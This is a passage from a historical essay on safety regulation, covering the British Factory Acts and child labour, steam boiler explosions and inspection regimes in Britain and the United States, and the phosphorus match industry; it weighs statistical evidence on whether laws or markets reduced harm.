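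Some owners didn't believe him. One member of the committee could not see how the mood of the workers could affect the output of a machine. Others may have wanted to shorten the day but felt unable to do it alone. Charles Turner Thackrah, a Leeds doctor, described in 1831 how competition had gradually shortened the dinner hour. A large manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to come back five minutes early, and other mills promptly did the same. Five minutes became ten, and then owners found that people could eat breakfast while they worked. The extra output allowed one firm to cut its prices, which forced the rest to follow. Thackrah thought that the owners he knew were humane, but that none of them could now shorten the day without losing money, and that only a law could help.

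The Greg family, who owned Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, offered their workers secure jobs and a decent standard of living, and many former apprentices stayed, married and sent their own children to work in the mill. According to You and Tertzakian, the Gregs kept taking workhouse apprentices until 1847, long after most of the industry had stopped. In the spring of 1851, 36 of the 406 people on their wage books were half-timers under 13, each earning 1s 3d a week. Even a mill with a reputation for kindness employed young children, so a code written by model employers might well have allowed child labour.

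Mill owners who asked for legislation had several reasons. Peel said that his factories were badly managed and that he had no time to put them right, so the 1802 Act was partly a way to control his own managers. The large manufacturers who supported the 1831 Act were more concerned about cost. They were ready to accept a 12-hour day and wanted to stop smaller firms nearby from undercutting them by working longer. The royal commission that recommended paid inspectors in 1833 noted, rather cynically, that the idea had come chiefly from owners who wanted to bring other mills' hours down to their own.

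However, British law could not bind foreign competitors, and owners who opposed the Acts argued for decades that Britain would lose trade as a result. *The Industrial Revolution*, a later history, considers this danger real because the United States and France together already produced two-thirds as much cotton cloth and yarn as Britain.

### Did the Acts reduce the number of children?

Clark Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) argues that the Acts contributed much less than economic change to the decline of child labour. In his view, steam power replaced the water mills that had used the most children, and the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, needed fewer child helpers. Rising incomes also allowed more parents to keep their children at home. He regards the Acts as a small tax on child labour, because fines were low and enforcement was lax. He notes that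 inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after their 1835 census of factories, so any decline up to that date needs another explanation.

The share of cotton workers who were under 18 fell between the late 1810s and 1835. Galbi reports that it was 47% in Manchester, 58% in Stockport and 65% in Preston in surveys from 1816 to 1819, and 39%, 36% and 47% by 1835. He argues that the first mills could find few adults who were used to factory discipline, so they trained children, who grew up into a supply of experienced adult workers. If he is right, the industry came to need fewer children without anybody intending it.

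Events after 1835 are harder to explain this way. The economist Tuttle reproduces a series on the share of cotton workers under 13, which the historian S. J. Chapman calculated from the inspectors' returns.

| Year | Share under 13 |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 4.7% |
| 1847 | 5.8% |
| 1850 | 4.6% |
| 1856 | 6.5% |
| 1867 | 8.8% |
| 1869 | 10.4% |
| 1870 | 9.6% |

The share of workers under 13 fell by almost two-thirds between 1835 and 1838. In Stockport, where the earlier decline was fastest, the share under 18 had been falling by less than 3% a year. If the share under 13 had fallen at that rate after 1835, it would still have been above 12% in 1838. A switch to steam power would not explain the rest of the fall either. For textile mills as a whole, Nardinelli's figures show a fall from 15.9% to 7.9% over the same three years, and he estimates that in 1835 children made up about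 14% of the workforce in steam-powered mills and 21% in water-powered ones. Even if every water mill had switched to steam, the total would have dropped by only about two percentage points, or about five if the 11% he gives for Manchester is used instead of 14%.

His point about enforcement both supports and weakens his argument. The inspectors began work after the 1835 census, the limit on the hours of 12-year-olds took effect in March 1836, and the recorded number of young children employed then collapsed.

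But some of these children may have disappeared only on paper. Few had proof of age, since civil registration of births began only in 1837, and the Act required only a surgeon's certificate that a child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. Inspectors found certificates from dentists and cow-doctors. Parents sent an older child to the surgeon and then gave the certificate to a younger one. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each.

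The recorded fall in the share of cotton workers under 13 is probably larger than the real one, because the 1833 Act gave owners a reason to lie about children's ages. Nardinelli notes that before 1833 they had no reason to hide children, since Parliament would hesitate to restrict an industry that seemed unable to do without them. Once inspectors were at work, a child who passed for 13 could work 12 hours a day and skip school. The recorded share fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838. If half of that drop was due to children who stayed on with false certificates, the true share in 1838 would have been about 9%.

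It is unlikely that all employers passed off younger children as old enough to work a full day. In 1838 a parliamentary committee heard that mills could not find enough children to work in shifts, and that weekly pay for children old enough to work a full day had recently risen from 2s 2d to 4s 8d. Employers would hardly have doubled older children's pay if they could easily have passed off younger ones.

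The rise after 1850 shows that mills still wanted young children, but it does not necessarily mean the law failed, because the half-time system allowed two children to share a job that one had done before. If children under 13 worked 12 hours a day in 1835 and 6½ in 1869, then for every 100 cotton workers, children did about 161 hours of work a day in 1835 and 68 in 1869. Children's share of the workforce fell by less than a quarter over that period, while their hours per 100 workers fell by more than half.

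### Finding the missing children

The Acts also produced the records that You and Tertzakian used to check the official statistics. From 1844 mills had to keep age certificates and school registers for their half-timers, and good sets survive from Quarry Bank and from the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. The two historians used the registers to list every half-timer working at these mills in the week of the 1851 census. They then searched the census returns for each child, using the parents' names and addresses from the age certificates.

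They found 184 of the 208 children in the census, which listed a cotton job for 116 of them and described almost all the others simply as scholars. The census therefore missed 37% of these working children, which they round to a third. Parents tended to leave out their youngest working children, who had started recently and earned little, but reported the jobs of older brothers and sisters. Particular census-takers were not the main cause of the omissions.

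After correcting for this, they estimate that at least 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851. The inspectors had reported a fall from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. You and Tertzakian conclude that this sharp drop after the 1833 Act never happened, and that neither new machinery nor the early Acts reduced child labour quickly.

The claims about the census are well supported, but the comparison with the inspectors' figures is weaker. The inspectors counted children in mills, while the census also included people who spun or wove at home or in small workshops. Even before any correction, the census figure is about 48,000 children. The industry was also growing, so the number of children could rise while their share of the workforce fell.

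The Strutts' employment books are better evidence that the decline was uneven. Children under 13 made up 18% of their workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, when the inspectors' national figure was below 10%. The share then fell to 11.5% in 1844, but the number of children stayed roughly level from 1845 to 1860. You and Tertzakian suggest that large firms could more easily afford to run schools and organize shifts. If so, the Strutts may have kept their children while smaller mills let theirs go.

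Both firms had advanced machinery, which counts against the view that technology drove children out. In 1851, Quarry Bank had no half-timers left in the rooms with improved spinning frames, but it had 16 in winding, 11 in mule spinning and 9 in carding, where cotton fibres are combed straight. Better machines had removed some children's jobs, but higher output had created others.

Jane Humphries finds evidence that child labour intensified from the 1790s to the 1850s in autobiographies covering a much wider range of trades than cotton. Among people born during the Industrial Revolution, the average age at starting work fell below ten. Child labour could still have fallen in the mills, because cotton employed only about 1.5% of children aged 8 to 12 in 1851, even on the corrected figures. There are too few autobiographies to show what happened in the years just after a particular Act, but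 they cast doubt on the idea that a growing economy was steadily taking children out of work before Parliament stepped in.

### Compulsion, self-interest and the size of the fines

Marx followed the inspectors' reports closely and admired Horner. He argued in *Capital Volume One* that capital takes no account of workers' health or length of life unless society compels it to. This is false of some owners, since Owen and Arkwright both did more than the law required, but it is much more accurate as a claim about a competitive industry. Most owners did not follow their example, and Thackrah saw the working day get longer under masters who were not cruel.

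The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act helped some mill owners at the expense of others. Large steam-powered mills used fewer young children and could run regular hours. Water mills needed more children and ran late to make up for time lost to droughts and floods. In Marvel's account, restricting both practices would raise water mills' costs and the price of yarn, which would benefit the steam-powered firms.

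Several facts support him. Nardinelli puts the share of children in water-powered mills at one and a half to three times that in steam-powered ones. Parliament had once allowed mills to make up lost time at night, but the 1833 Act gave water mills only three extra hours a week, between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. Large manufacturers also lobbied for inspectors. But Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills, which relied heavily on water power, prospered under the Act and kept their half-timers. A mill's size may have mattered more than its source of power.

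Both theories depend on the Act having had real force, and the record of prosecutions gives reason to doubt that it did. Fines ran from £1 to £20, and a magistrate could go below £1 if an offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, describes the case that Horner brought in 1837 against the Ashworths of Bolton, a prominent firm with a good reputation as an employer. The owners sat in court beside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technicalities and imposed the minimum fine of £1 on each of the other three. With costs, the firm paid £5 11s. Cawood concludes that paying was cheaper than ceasing to employ the children. When Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, the magistrates accepted that it had broken the law but acquitted it and fined the child's father £1 instead.

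Many magistrates in the cotton districts were mill owners. The 1831 Act had barred them from hearing factory cases, but the 1833 Act repealed it without renewing the ban. In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of his last seven prosecutions. Some of the enforcers were also unreliable. One of Horner's assistants lost his post for taking money from mill owners, and James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, preferred to speak to offenders privately rather than prosecute them. Historians still disagree about the overall result. *Success or failure?* (Bartrip, 1985) replied to an article by A. E. Peacock that called the prosecutions successful.

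Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that the 12-hour limit for young people was probably working in nine mills out of ten, even though fines like these might not have deterred an owner who cared only about money. In a later report, available on The Peel Web, he wrote that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, though he had to prosecute many others. He attributed the compliance to owners watching one another. Competitors who had closed for the night could see the lights of a mill that ran late. But nobody outside could tell whether a ten-year-old had worked eight hours or twelve, and owners broke the rules on children's hours much more often.

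This fits the theory of repeated dealings, which holds that firms keep an agreement only if they can see when someone breaks it. It also qualifies the accounts of both Marx and Marvel. Weak compulsion was enough for the 12-hour limit, because most owners were willing to obey it if others did, but not for the rules on younger children, which workers resisted as well as owners. Spinners often hired and paid their own child helpers, and some parents moved their children from half-time mills to places where they could earn a full wage.

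Relations between the inspectors and the large owners later worsened. In 1855 manufacturers who objected to the rules on fencing machinery formed an association, with Henry Ashworth of the Bolton firm as president, and petitioned the government to remove Horner, but it refused. Their attempt to remove the strictest enforcer of the Acts is hard to explain if the Acts simply served the interests of big manufacturers.

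### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* In one respect it was, because mills relied less and less on workers under 18. But Thackrah's account suggests that hours were getting longer and breaks shorter. Before 1833 the market was changing who worked in the mills without making the work easier for the children who remained.

2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* They did not. The worst conditions that Peel's committee heard about were in makeshift mills, which owners had put together from two or more cottages and a steam engine. The early Acts did little better. One witness said in 1832 that most Manchester mills obeyed the law, while those eight or ten miles away openly broke it.

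3. *What did the law add?* The 1802 and 1819 Acts added little beyond the principle that Parliament could regulate factories. The 1833 Act probably caused a real fall in the number of children under 13 within about three years of taking effect, but false certificates make its size uncertain. It could be anywhere from a small part of the recorded drop to most of it. The clearest gain was in hours, since half-timers at mills that obeyed the 1844 Act worked little more than half as long as children had before.

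4. *What other pressures were at work?* Steam power, the self-acting mule and a growing supply of trained adults all reduced the need for children, and rising wages for men later made their earnings less important to families. Public pressure grew as well. From 1830 the campaigner Richard Oastler compared the Yorkshire mills to colonial slavery, and workers organized committees to demand a ten-hour day. Compulsory schooling, which came in the 1870s and 1880s, may have done more than any Factory Act to end the employment of young children, and that too was a law.

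## Steam boiler explosions: insurers, engineers and inspectors

The Factory Acts did not cover the boilers that powered the mills. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) quotes an inspector who reported a fatal explosion at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851 and regretted that his authority did not extend to such accidents. For the rest of the century, Britain left the safety of factory boilers to their owners and to private inspectors the owners could choose to hire. The United States did much the same on land, but Congress passed a weak safety law for steamboats in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852.

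### Why boilers burst

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel over a fire. It explodes if the steam pressure rises above what its plates can hold, or if the plates become too weak to hold the usual pressure. Low water is a common cause of weak plates, because water cools the metal it touches and the fire overheats any iron left exposed.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that the great majority of steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. On early boats the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning so they could leave sooner, and the water boiled away. An independent "doctor" pump, which kept working at the dock, came into wide use shortly before 1852.

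A safety valve releases steam when the pressure reaches a set level, but some British boiler-minders weighed the valve down with bricks to get more power. Inspectors can find weak plates by filling the boiler with cold water and raising the pressure well above the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without exploding.

Few engineers of the 1830s understood all this. One popular theory held that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. The US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. Their experiments included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report,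 and most engineers on the rivers didn't hear of it until 1849, when the Patent Office published long extracts in an edition of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Steamboat owners had little reason to pay for it themselves, since their competitors would have benefited too.

Some engineers saw no need to learn about explosions. In December 1850 the steamboat *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf, and one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in another. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a captain who saw the explosion and complained that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused that same day to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying he understood his business.

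### Two steamboat Acts

Several states passed boiler inspection laws from 1826 onward, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, describes them as virtually ineffective. The U.S. Congress passed its own law in 1838, soon after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people, and replaced most of the 1838 system in 1852. The table compares the 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* with the 1852 amending Act.

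| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | People whom a federal district judge thought competent | Local federal inspectors, under nine supervisors whom the President appointed |
| How they earned their pay | $5 per inspection, from the boat's owner | A salary from the Treasury |
| Boiler checks | Every six months, with no set test | A yearly test at 1½ times the working pressure, and further visits |
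| Engineers | Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them each year |
| Water supply at the dock | No rule, but crews had to open the safety valve | Enough water at all times, whether or not the boat was moving |

An inspector under the 1838 Act earned nothing unless owners hired him, so he had a reason to be lenient. The Act required only his opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use". Langlois and colleagues say that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even careful ones were of little use without a pressure test.

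The 1838 Act also relied on liability. If a boiler exploded, the court would presume the owner or crew negligent unless they proved otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, the weakness in liability that Shavell described.

Owners still paid for inspections after 1852, but they paid a fixed $20 to $35 a year to the Treasury. An inspector who accepted any other fee lost his post and could go to prison. If a boat failed inspection, its owner couldn't take it to a more lenient board, because no board could inspect it again until he had fixed the defects.

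Some of the pressure for this stricter system came from business. Eastern shipowners tended to oppose new legislation, but western owners wanted to change how inspectors earned their fees, and steamboat owners and other businessmen lobbied for licensed engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted licensing either to pass some of the cost of training on to the government and the engineers, or to solve a collective action problem by stopping competitors from hiring cheap, unqualified men.

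### Did the steamboat Acts work?

Langlois and colleagues tested the effects of both Acts on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. They used a corrected list of explosions from 1825 to 1860 and estimates of person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Their figures imply 17 explosions in 1825–29 and 69 in 1848–52. But travel grew 19-fold between those periods, so the rate fell from 38 explosions per billion person-miles to 8.

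They then estimated how the rate changed over time and after the 1852 Act, allowing for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The model uses logarithms, so the coefficient of −0.176 for each passing year means that explosions per person-mile fell by about 16% a year, other things equal (*e*^−0.176 = 0.84). The coefficient of −1.049 for the Act means that the rate was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been (*e*^−1.049 = 0.35), though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 34% to 81%. For deaths, the estimated reduction is 83%, but the model fits deaths much less well.

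They found no statistically significant effect for the 1838 Act. The explosion rate fell from 24 per billion person-miles in 1838 to 10 in 1839, but it had been as low as 9 in 1832, when there was no federal law. Soon after the Act passed, a U.S. Congress document said it had helped somewhat but fell far short. With so few explosions each year, a small benefit would be hard to detect.

Langlois and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the 1852 Act by projecting the earlier pattern forward. The table gives their rates per billion person-miles. The last two columns show the number of explosions, calculated by multiplying those rates by the distance travelled.

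| Year | Actual rate | Projected rate without the Act | Actual explosions | Projected explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 5 | 22 |
| 1854 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 19 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 7 | 18 |
| 1856 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3 | 17 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 5 | 15 |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7 | 13 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6 | 10 |

The paper prints two slightly different actual rates for 1854 and 1856, and the table uses those that match whole numbers of explosions. Over the eight years there were 47 explosions, whereas the projected rate implied about 130. But the gap narrowed, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stopped improving after 1856. If the projected rate had kept falling by 16% a year, it would have reached the actual 1860 level by about 1863. On that reading, the improvement would have happened without the Act, but roughly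 a decade later.

This depends on the 16% trend, which is steeper than the fall in the raw figures because it allows for boats becoming more crowded. Without that adjustment, the explosion rate fell by about 6.5% a year between 1825–29 and 1848–52, and by only about 2.4% a year after 1839–43. There would have been about 110 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the 6.5% decline had continued, and about 145 if the 2.4% decline had. The actual number was less than half of what would be expected from any of the three trends, but how long the benefit would have lasted depends on which trend is used.

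Better pumps and gauges were also spreading around this time and could explain part of the drop. When Langlois and colleagues tested other starting dates, they found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for the true date. This supports the Act as a cause of the drop, though it may have worked partly by forcing the slowest owners to install equipment that others already had.

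The paper is a first draft and covers only eight years under the new law. It also makes an arithmetical error in a test of whether the pattern of explosions changed in the 1850s. The printed result is 5.31, but the paper's own figures give about 3.9. This is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion stands. But the test is not very strong, because it fits four coefficients to nine years of data and counts 1852 as a year under the Act, which did not apply to western boilers until January 1853.

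### Was the unregulated system failing?

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke gave a less favourable account of the years before regulation. Langlois and colleagues summarise him as arguing that the unregulated system was failing, and that public outrage and pressure from scientists and engineers gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. They reply that travel was becoming safer from the beginning. They estimate that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was of the same order as the risk of dying in a car during most of the twentieth century, though their estimate leaves out deaths from fires, collisions and sunken trees.

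Both accounts fit the figures. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 90 people in 1825–29 and about 900 in 1848–52, so newspaper readers could reasonably think the problem was getting worse. But the risk of death per mile travelled had fallen by nearly half. Owners and engineers were making boats safer, but not quickly enough to offset the growth in traffic. Burke was still right that the 1852 Act made a large difference.

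Supporters of the Act exaggerated its success. In an 1853 letter, printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, one of them claimed that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852 and 10 in 1853. That is still a large drop, but the figure was back above 100 in 1854.

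The inspectors also made mistakes. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats. Its alloy was supposed to melt and give a warning when a boiler overheated. According to Bernhardt, the device apparently did not work well, and engineers resented it as a "humbug" that took away control of their own machinery. Their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s. Shavell's warning that regulators may know less than the people they regulate applies here, though the law as a whole prevented many explosions.

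Punishment could be mild. After the *Ocean Spray* disaster, a correspondent complained in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* that the inspectors had done nothing except revoke the engineer's licence. The Act also did not prevent the worst American steamboat disaster, in April 1865, when boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, blames unsafe boilers in general on a near-absence of inspections in this period, but passenger steamboats had been under federal inspection for 12 years when the *Sultana* exploded.

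### Private inspectors in Manchester

Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards* contrasts France, where the government imposed technical standards on high-pressure steam engines from the 1820s, with Britain, which trusted its manufacturers. By the 1840s Britain had thousands of high-pressure boilers, often in the care of people with little training. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

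Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, to 483 in the 1860s, with 710. Better record-keeping explains some of this rise, but Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. Some of the victims had no connection to the business. When a boiler burst at a bobbin factory next to a school, the building fell on 25 children in the playground and killed eight.

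In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn began organising Manchester manufacturers to hire their own inspectors. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The Manchester Steam Users' Association charged £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors wrote reports and gave advice that members were free to ignore. By January 1855, 271 of the 635 steam users invited by Fairbairn's group had joined. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes it as Britain's first boiler inspection authority.

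Some owners stayed away because the association did not insure them. If a boiler exploded after an inspection, the association lost nothing. In 1859 a competitor, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, began to sell inspection and insurance together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability for boilers it had inspected.

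In principle, an insurer that has to pay for an explosion will want to inspect the boiler properly. But many British owners insured their boilers for only a token sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection. With so little money at risk, the insurer sometimes didn't bother to inspect.

Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated in 1870 that private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The inspectors had little power over their own clients. Many owners did not want to stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to cancel the policy or inspect only the outside. The company's chairman told a parliamentary committee that if a boiler failed inspection, his inspectors could only refuse to renew the insurance. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

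Bartrip says that the private inspection bodies had good safety records. But witnesses suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were mostly the careful ones, and insurers made their records look better by rejecting the worst boilers, which could then explode without counting against them. Because of this selection, the records do not show how much inspection itself improved safety.

The courts put little pressure on careless owners. A boiler-maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An injured worker usually could not win damages if a fellow employee had caused the accident, and few could afford to sue. Coroners often had no money to pay an engineer to testify at inquests, and juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death.

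Three MPs introduced a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869, and it failed after a boiler insurance company lobbied against it. A parliamentary committee then considered the question. Many of its members were manufacturers or merchants, and its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared owners would feel less responsible for safety if an official had approved their boilers. It proposed instead that owners should have to prove an explosion was not their fault, but Parliament did not pass this either.

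The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which the Manchester association drafted, required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them. It did not require inspections or qualified boiler-minders. Unions tried repeatedly during the 1880s to make inspection compulsory but failed. An Act of 1890 extended the reporting rules to ships, mines and homes.

There is little sign that the 1882 Act prevented explosions. Bartrip's figures show 118 explosions in the three years before 1882 and 117 in the three years after. However, compulsory reporting may have revealed more explosions, and the number of boilers was growing.

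British boilers nevertheless became much safer without compulsory inspection. Explosions killed about 70 people a year in the 1860s and about 30 a year from 1883 to 1885, while the use of steam power grew rapidly. Bartrip thinks that mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron from 1865, was perhaps the most important improvement. He also considers machine riveting, private inspection, better medical care and an 1880 law that made it easier for workers to sue their employers, but he can't say how much each contributed. The decline in deaths is good evidence for the market account, although deaths rose for several decades before it began.

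### Hartford Steam Boiler and the engineers' code

In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866 to inspect the boilers it insured. According to Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler rules, the company's inspectors had made 3.8 million internal inspections by 1920. They found about 5.5 million defects, called 604,000 of them dangerous, and condemned 30,000 boilers.

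Hartford's inspectors found about 16 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections over the whole period, but only 6 per 100 in 1920. This suggests the boilers Hartford inspected were getting better, though the company may also have become more selective about its customers. The engineer Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, said that inspectors found a tenth of boilers to be in a dangerous condition. He assumed that all uninspected boilers were defective, which may have been a sensible guess but was not based on measurement.

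Boiler explosions continued alongside private inspection. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports Hartford's national count of 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. The largest group, 47, was in sawmills and other woodworking mills. By the early 1900s, Cook reports, 300 to 400 violent explosions a year were killing 400 to 500 people. The country had many more boilers by then, and owners were running them harder. ASME puts typical steam pressure at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, so owners probably used some of the added strength of better boilers to get more power instead of more safety.

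Meier, in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903), counted 157 explosions in cities and towns and 1,985 in country districts between 1886 and 1896. A rural sawmill was harder for an inspector to reach than a city factory, but without knowing how many boilers each area had, we can't tell how much inspection contributed to the difference. Meier, who was working with the boiler manufacturers' association on uniform standards, also described failed bills for compulsory inspection and said that the owners who most needed inspection opposed it most strongly.

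On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and destroyed the building. ASME gives the toll as 58 dead and 117 injured. Over the next few years Massachusetts adopted the first state boiler code, which limited steam pressures and set rules for parts such as rivets. Ohio and Michigan followed with their own codes. A boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next, which made it expensive for manufacturers to sell across state lines.

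ASME began work on a uniform code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Some engineers thought it too complicated, and some manufacturers objected to its limits on pressure. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, called the code propaganda for state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

ASME could not force anyone to follow its code, but the states could. California made the code compulsory for new boilers in 1917, after committees of manufacturers, insurers, boiler users, unions and officials had worked out the details. Existing boilers could stay in use, but older ones had to run at lower pressures. Western manufacturers worried that they would lose their market to eastern firms under uniform rules. But according to Cook, the leading California manufacturer built more boilers in the three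 years after the code took effect than in the previous ten, and at 30% lower cost.

California also let insurers continue to inspect many boilers. A boiler that an insurer had checked did not need a state inspection, but the insurer's inspector had to hold a certificate of competency and report to the state within 21 days. Insurers also had to tell the state when they cancelled a policy. State officials therefore learned of rejected boilers and could act, whereas in Britain a rejected boiler could keep running without officials knowing.

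Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted parts of the code by law. ASME says equipment built to its rules has an outstanding safety record, but gives no accident figures from before and after the states adopted the code. This makes the number of lives the code saved much harder to estimate than the number saved by the steamboat Act of 1852.

### The four questions

1. *Was safety improving before the law?* On the western rivers it was, for each mile travelled. In British factories things seem to have got worse until about 1870 and then improved a great deal, long before any law required inspection. For American factories the evidence is unclear, because the number of boilers was growing along with the number of explosions.

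2. *Did voluntary measures reach the laggards?* Mostly not. An insurer could protect itself from a dangerous boiler by refusing to cover it, but this did not protect the people who worked beside it. Voluntary inspection did give the states trained inspectors and long experience to draw on when they made it compulsory.

3. *What did the law add?* The steamboat Act of 1852 probably cut explosions by more than half in its first eight years, although the benefit may have been temporary. The Acts of 1838 and 1882 had no measurable effect. Neither set a definite standard for boilers or gave anyone an independent duty to enforce one. American state codes did both, but their effect on deaths is uncertain.

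4. *What other pressures were at work?* Better materials and publicly funded research made boilers safer everywhere. Steamboat ownership also became more concentrated. Groups of five or more people owned 24% of western boats in 1830 and 14% in 1860, and an owner with a larger stake had more reason to supervise the crew. The threat of regulation helped to create the Manchester association, which then helped to delay regulation for decades. In California the power to write boiler rules came from the laws on workers' compensation, which also gave employers a direct financial interest in preventing accidents.

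## White phosphorus matches: a known danger with a known substitute

Match manufacturers could plead ignorance only briefly, unlike steamboat owners in the 1830s, who could fairly say that nobody understood why boilers burst. Manufacturers began using white phosphorus in the early 1830s because it made a match that lit on any rough surface. In 1838 a Viennese doctor diagnosed the jaw disease it caused in Marie Jankovits, a match worker. Matches that were safe to make went on sale in the 1850s, and by the late 1890s one kind was just as convenient as the white phosphorus match. Yet Britain did not ban white phosphorus matches until 1908, and the United States did not tax them out of existence until 1912.

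### Phossy jaw

Workers were exposed to phosphorus vapour in the rooms where they mixed the paste and dipped, dried and boxed the matches, and to particles that stuck to their fingers and food. John Andrews, who investigated the disease for the US Bureau of Labor (1910), gave the usual explanation that phosphorus entered through decayed teeth and started an inflammation that spread along the jaw. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out, and the bone slowly died and came away in pus. Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw.

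Fewer than 1% of British match workers developed "phossy jaw", compared with 2 to 3% in France. Symptoms typically began after three or four years in the trade, according to Lehmann's *Match-making in Britain from 1827 to 1910* (2017). At Bryant and May, the largest British firm, almost one case in five was fatal.

Adam Smith thought that trades known to be very unhealthy paid well, but making matches did not. Women who filled boxes at Bryant and May in 1888 earned 4 to 9 shillings a week, and Lehmann describes East Londoners as so short of work that they took any job, however hazardous. When 1,400 of the firm's workers went on strike that year, they were more concerned about wages and fines than about phosphorus. An employer who removed the danger would probably have saved very little in wages.

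### Two safer matches

Safety matches use red phosphorus, which is harmless when pure, and put it on the box instead of the match head. Manufacturers make it by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel. Bryant and May acquired the British patent for safety matches in 1855 and set up its first factory to make them. But customers preferred strike-anywhere matches, known as lucifers, and by 1880 the firm was one of the largest producers of white phosphorus matches.

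The French government ran match-making as a state monopoly, so it had to compensate its own sick workers, and the payments were using up the revenue. It asked its scientists for a substitute, and they found that phosphorus sesquisulphide made matches that would strike anywhere without poisoning anyone. France gave up white phosphorus in 1897. Unlike a private firm, the French state bore the cost of the disease and had no competitors to undercut it, though we can't tell which of these mattered more.

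Around 1904 an American company, which the Bureau of Labor did not name, put thousands of boxes of non-poisonous matches on the market. The matches struck perfectly well, and the company's president said they cost less than 5% more to make. The company labeled the boxes phosphorus-free, but most buyers had never heard of the disease and had no reason to pay extra, and the company went back to making poisonous matches.

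The extra cost was at most about 5%, or a quarter of a cent on a box of 500 to 1,000 matches that sold for about five cents. American factories made $5.6 million worth of matches in 1905, and 5% of that is about $280,000. Divided among the 2,300 or so workers whom Andrews found exposed to phosphorus in 1909, it comes to roughly $120 a year each. The average match worker earned about $350 a year, so exposed workers would have had to give up about a third of their pay to cover the cost, whereas customers could have covered it almost without noticing. But customers were not at risk, except for small children who sucked the match heads.

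### The Salvation Army's factory

In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a factory near Bryant and May's that made only safety matches. It claimed to pay 25 to 50% more than other firms. Janssen reports in *‘Buy Cheap, Buy Dear!’* that a dozen boxes cost 2½d, twice the price of cheap lucifers.

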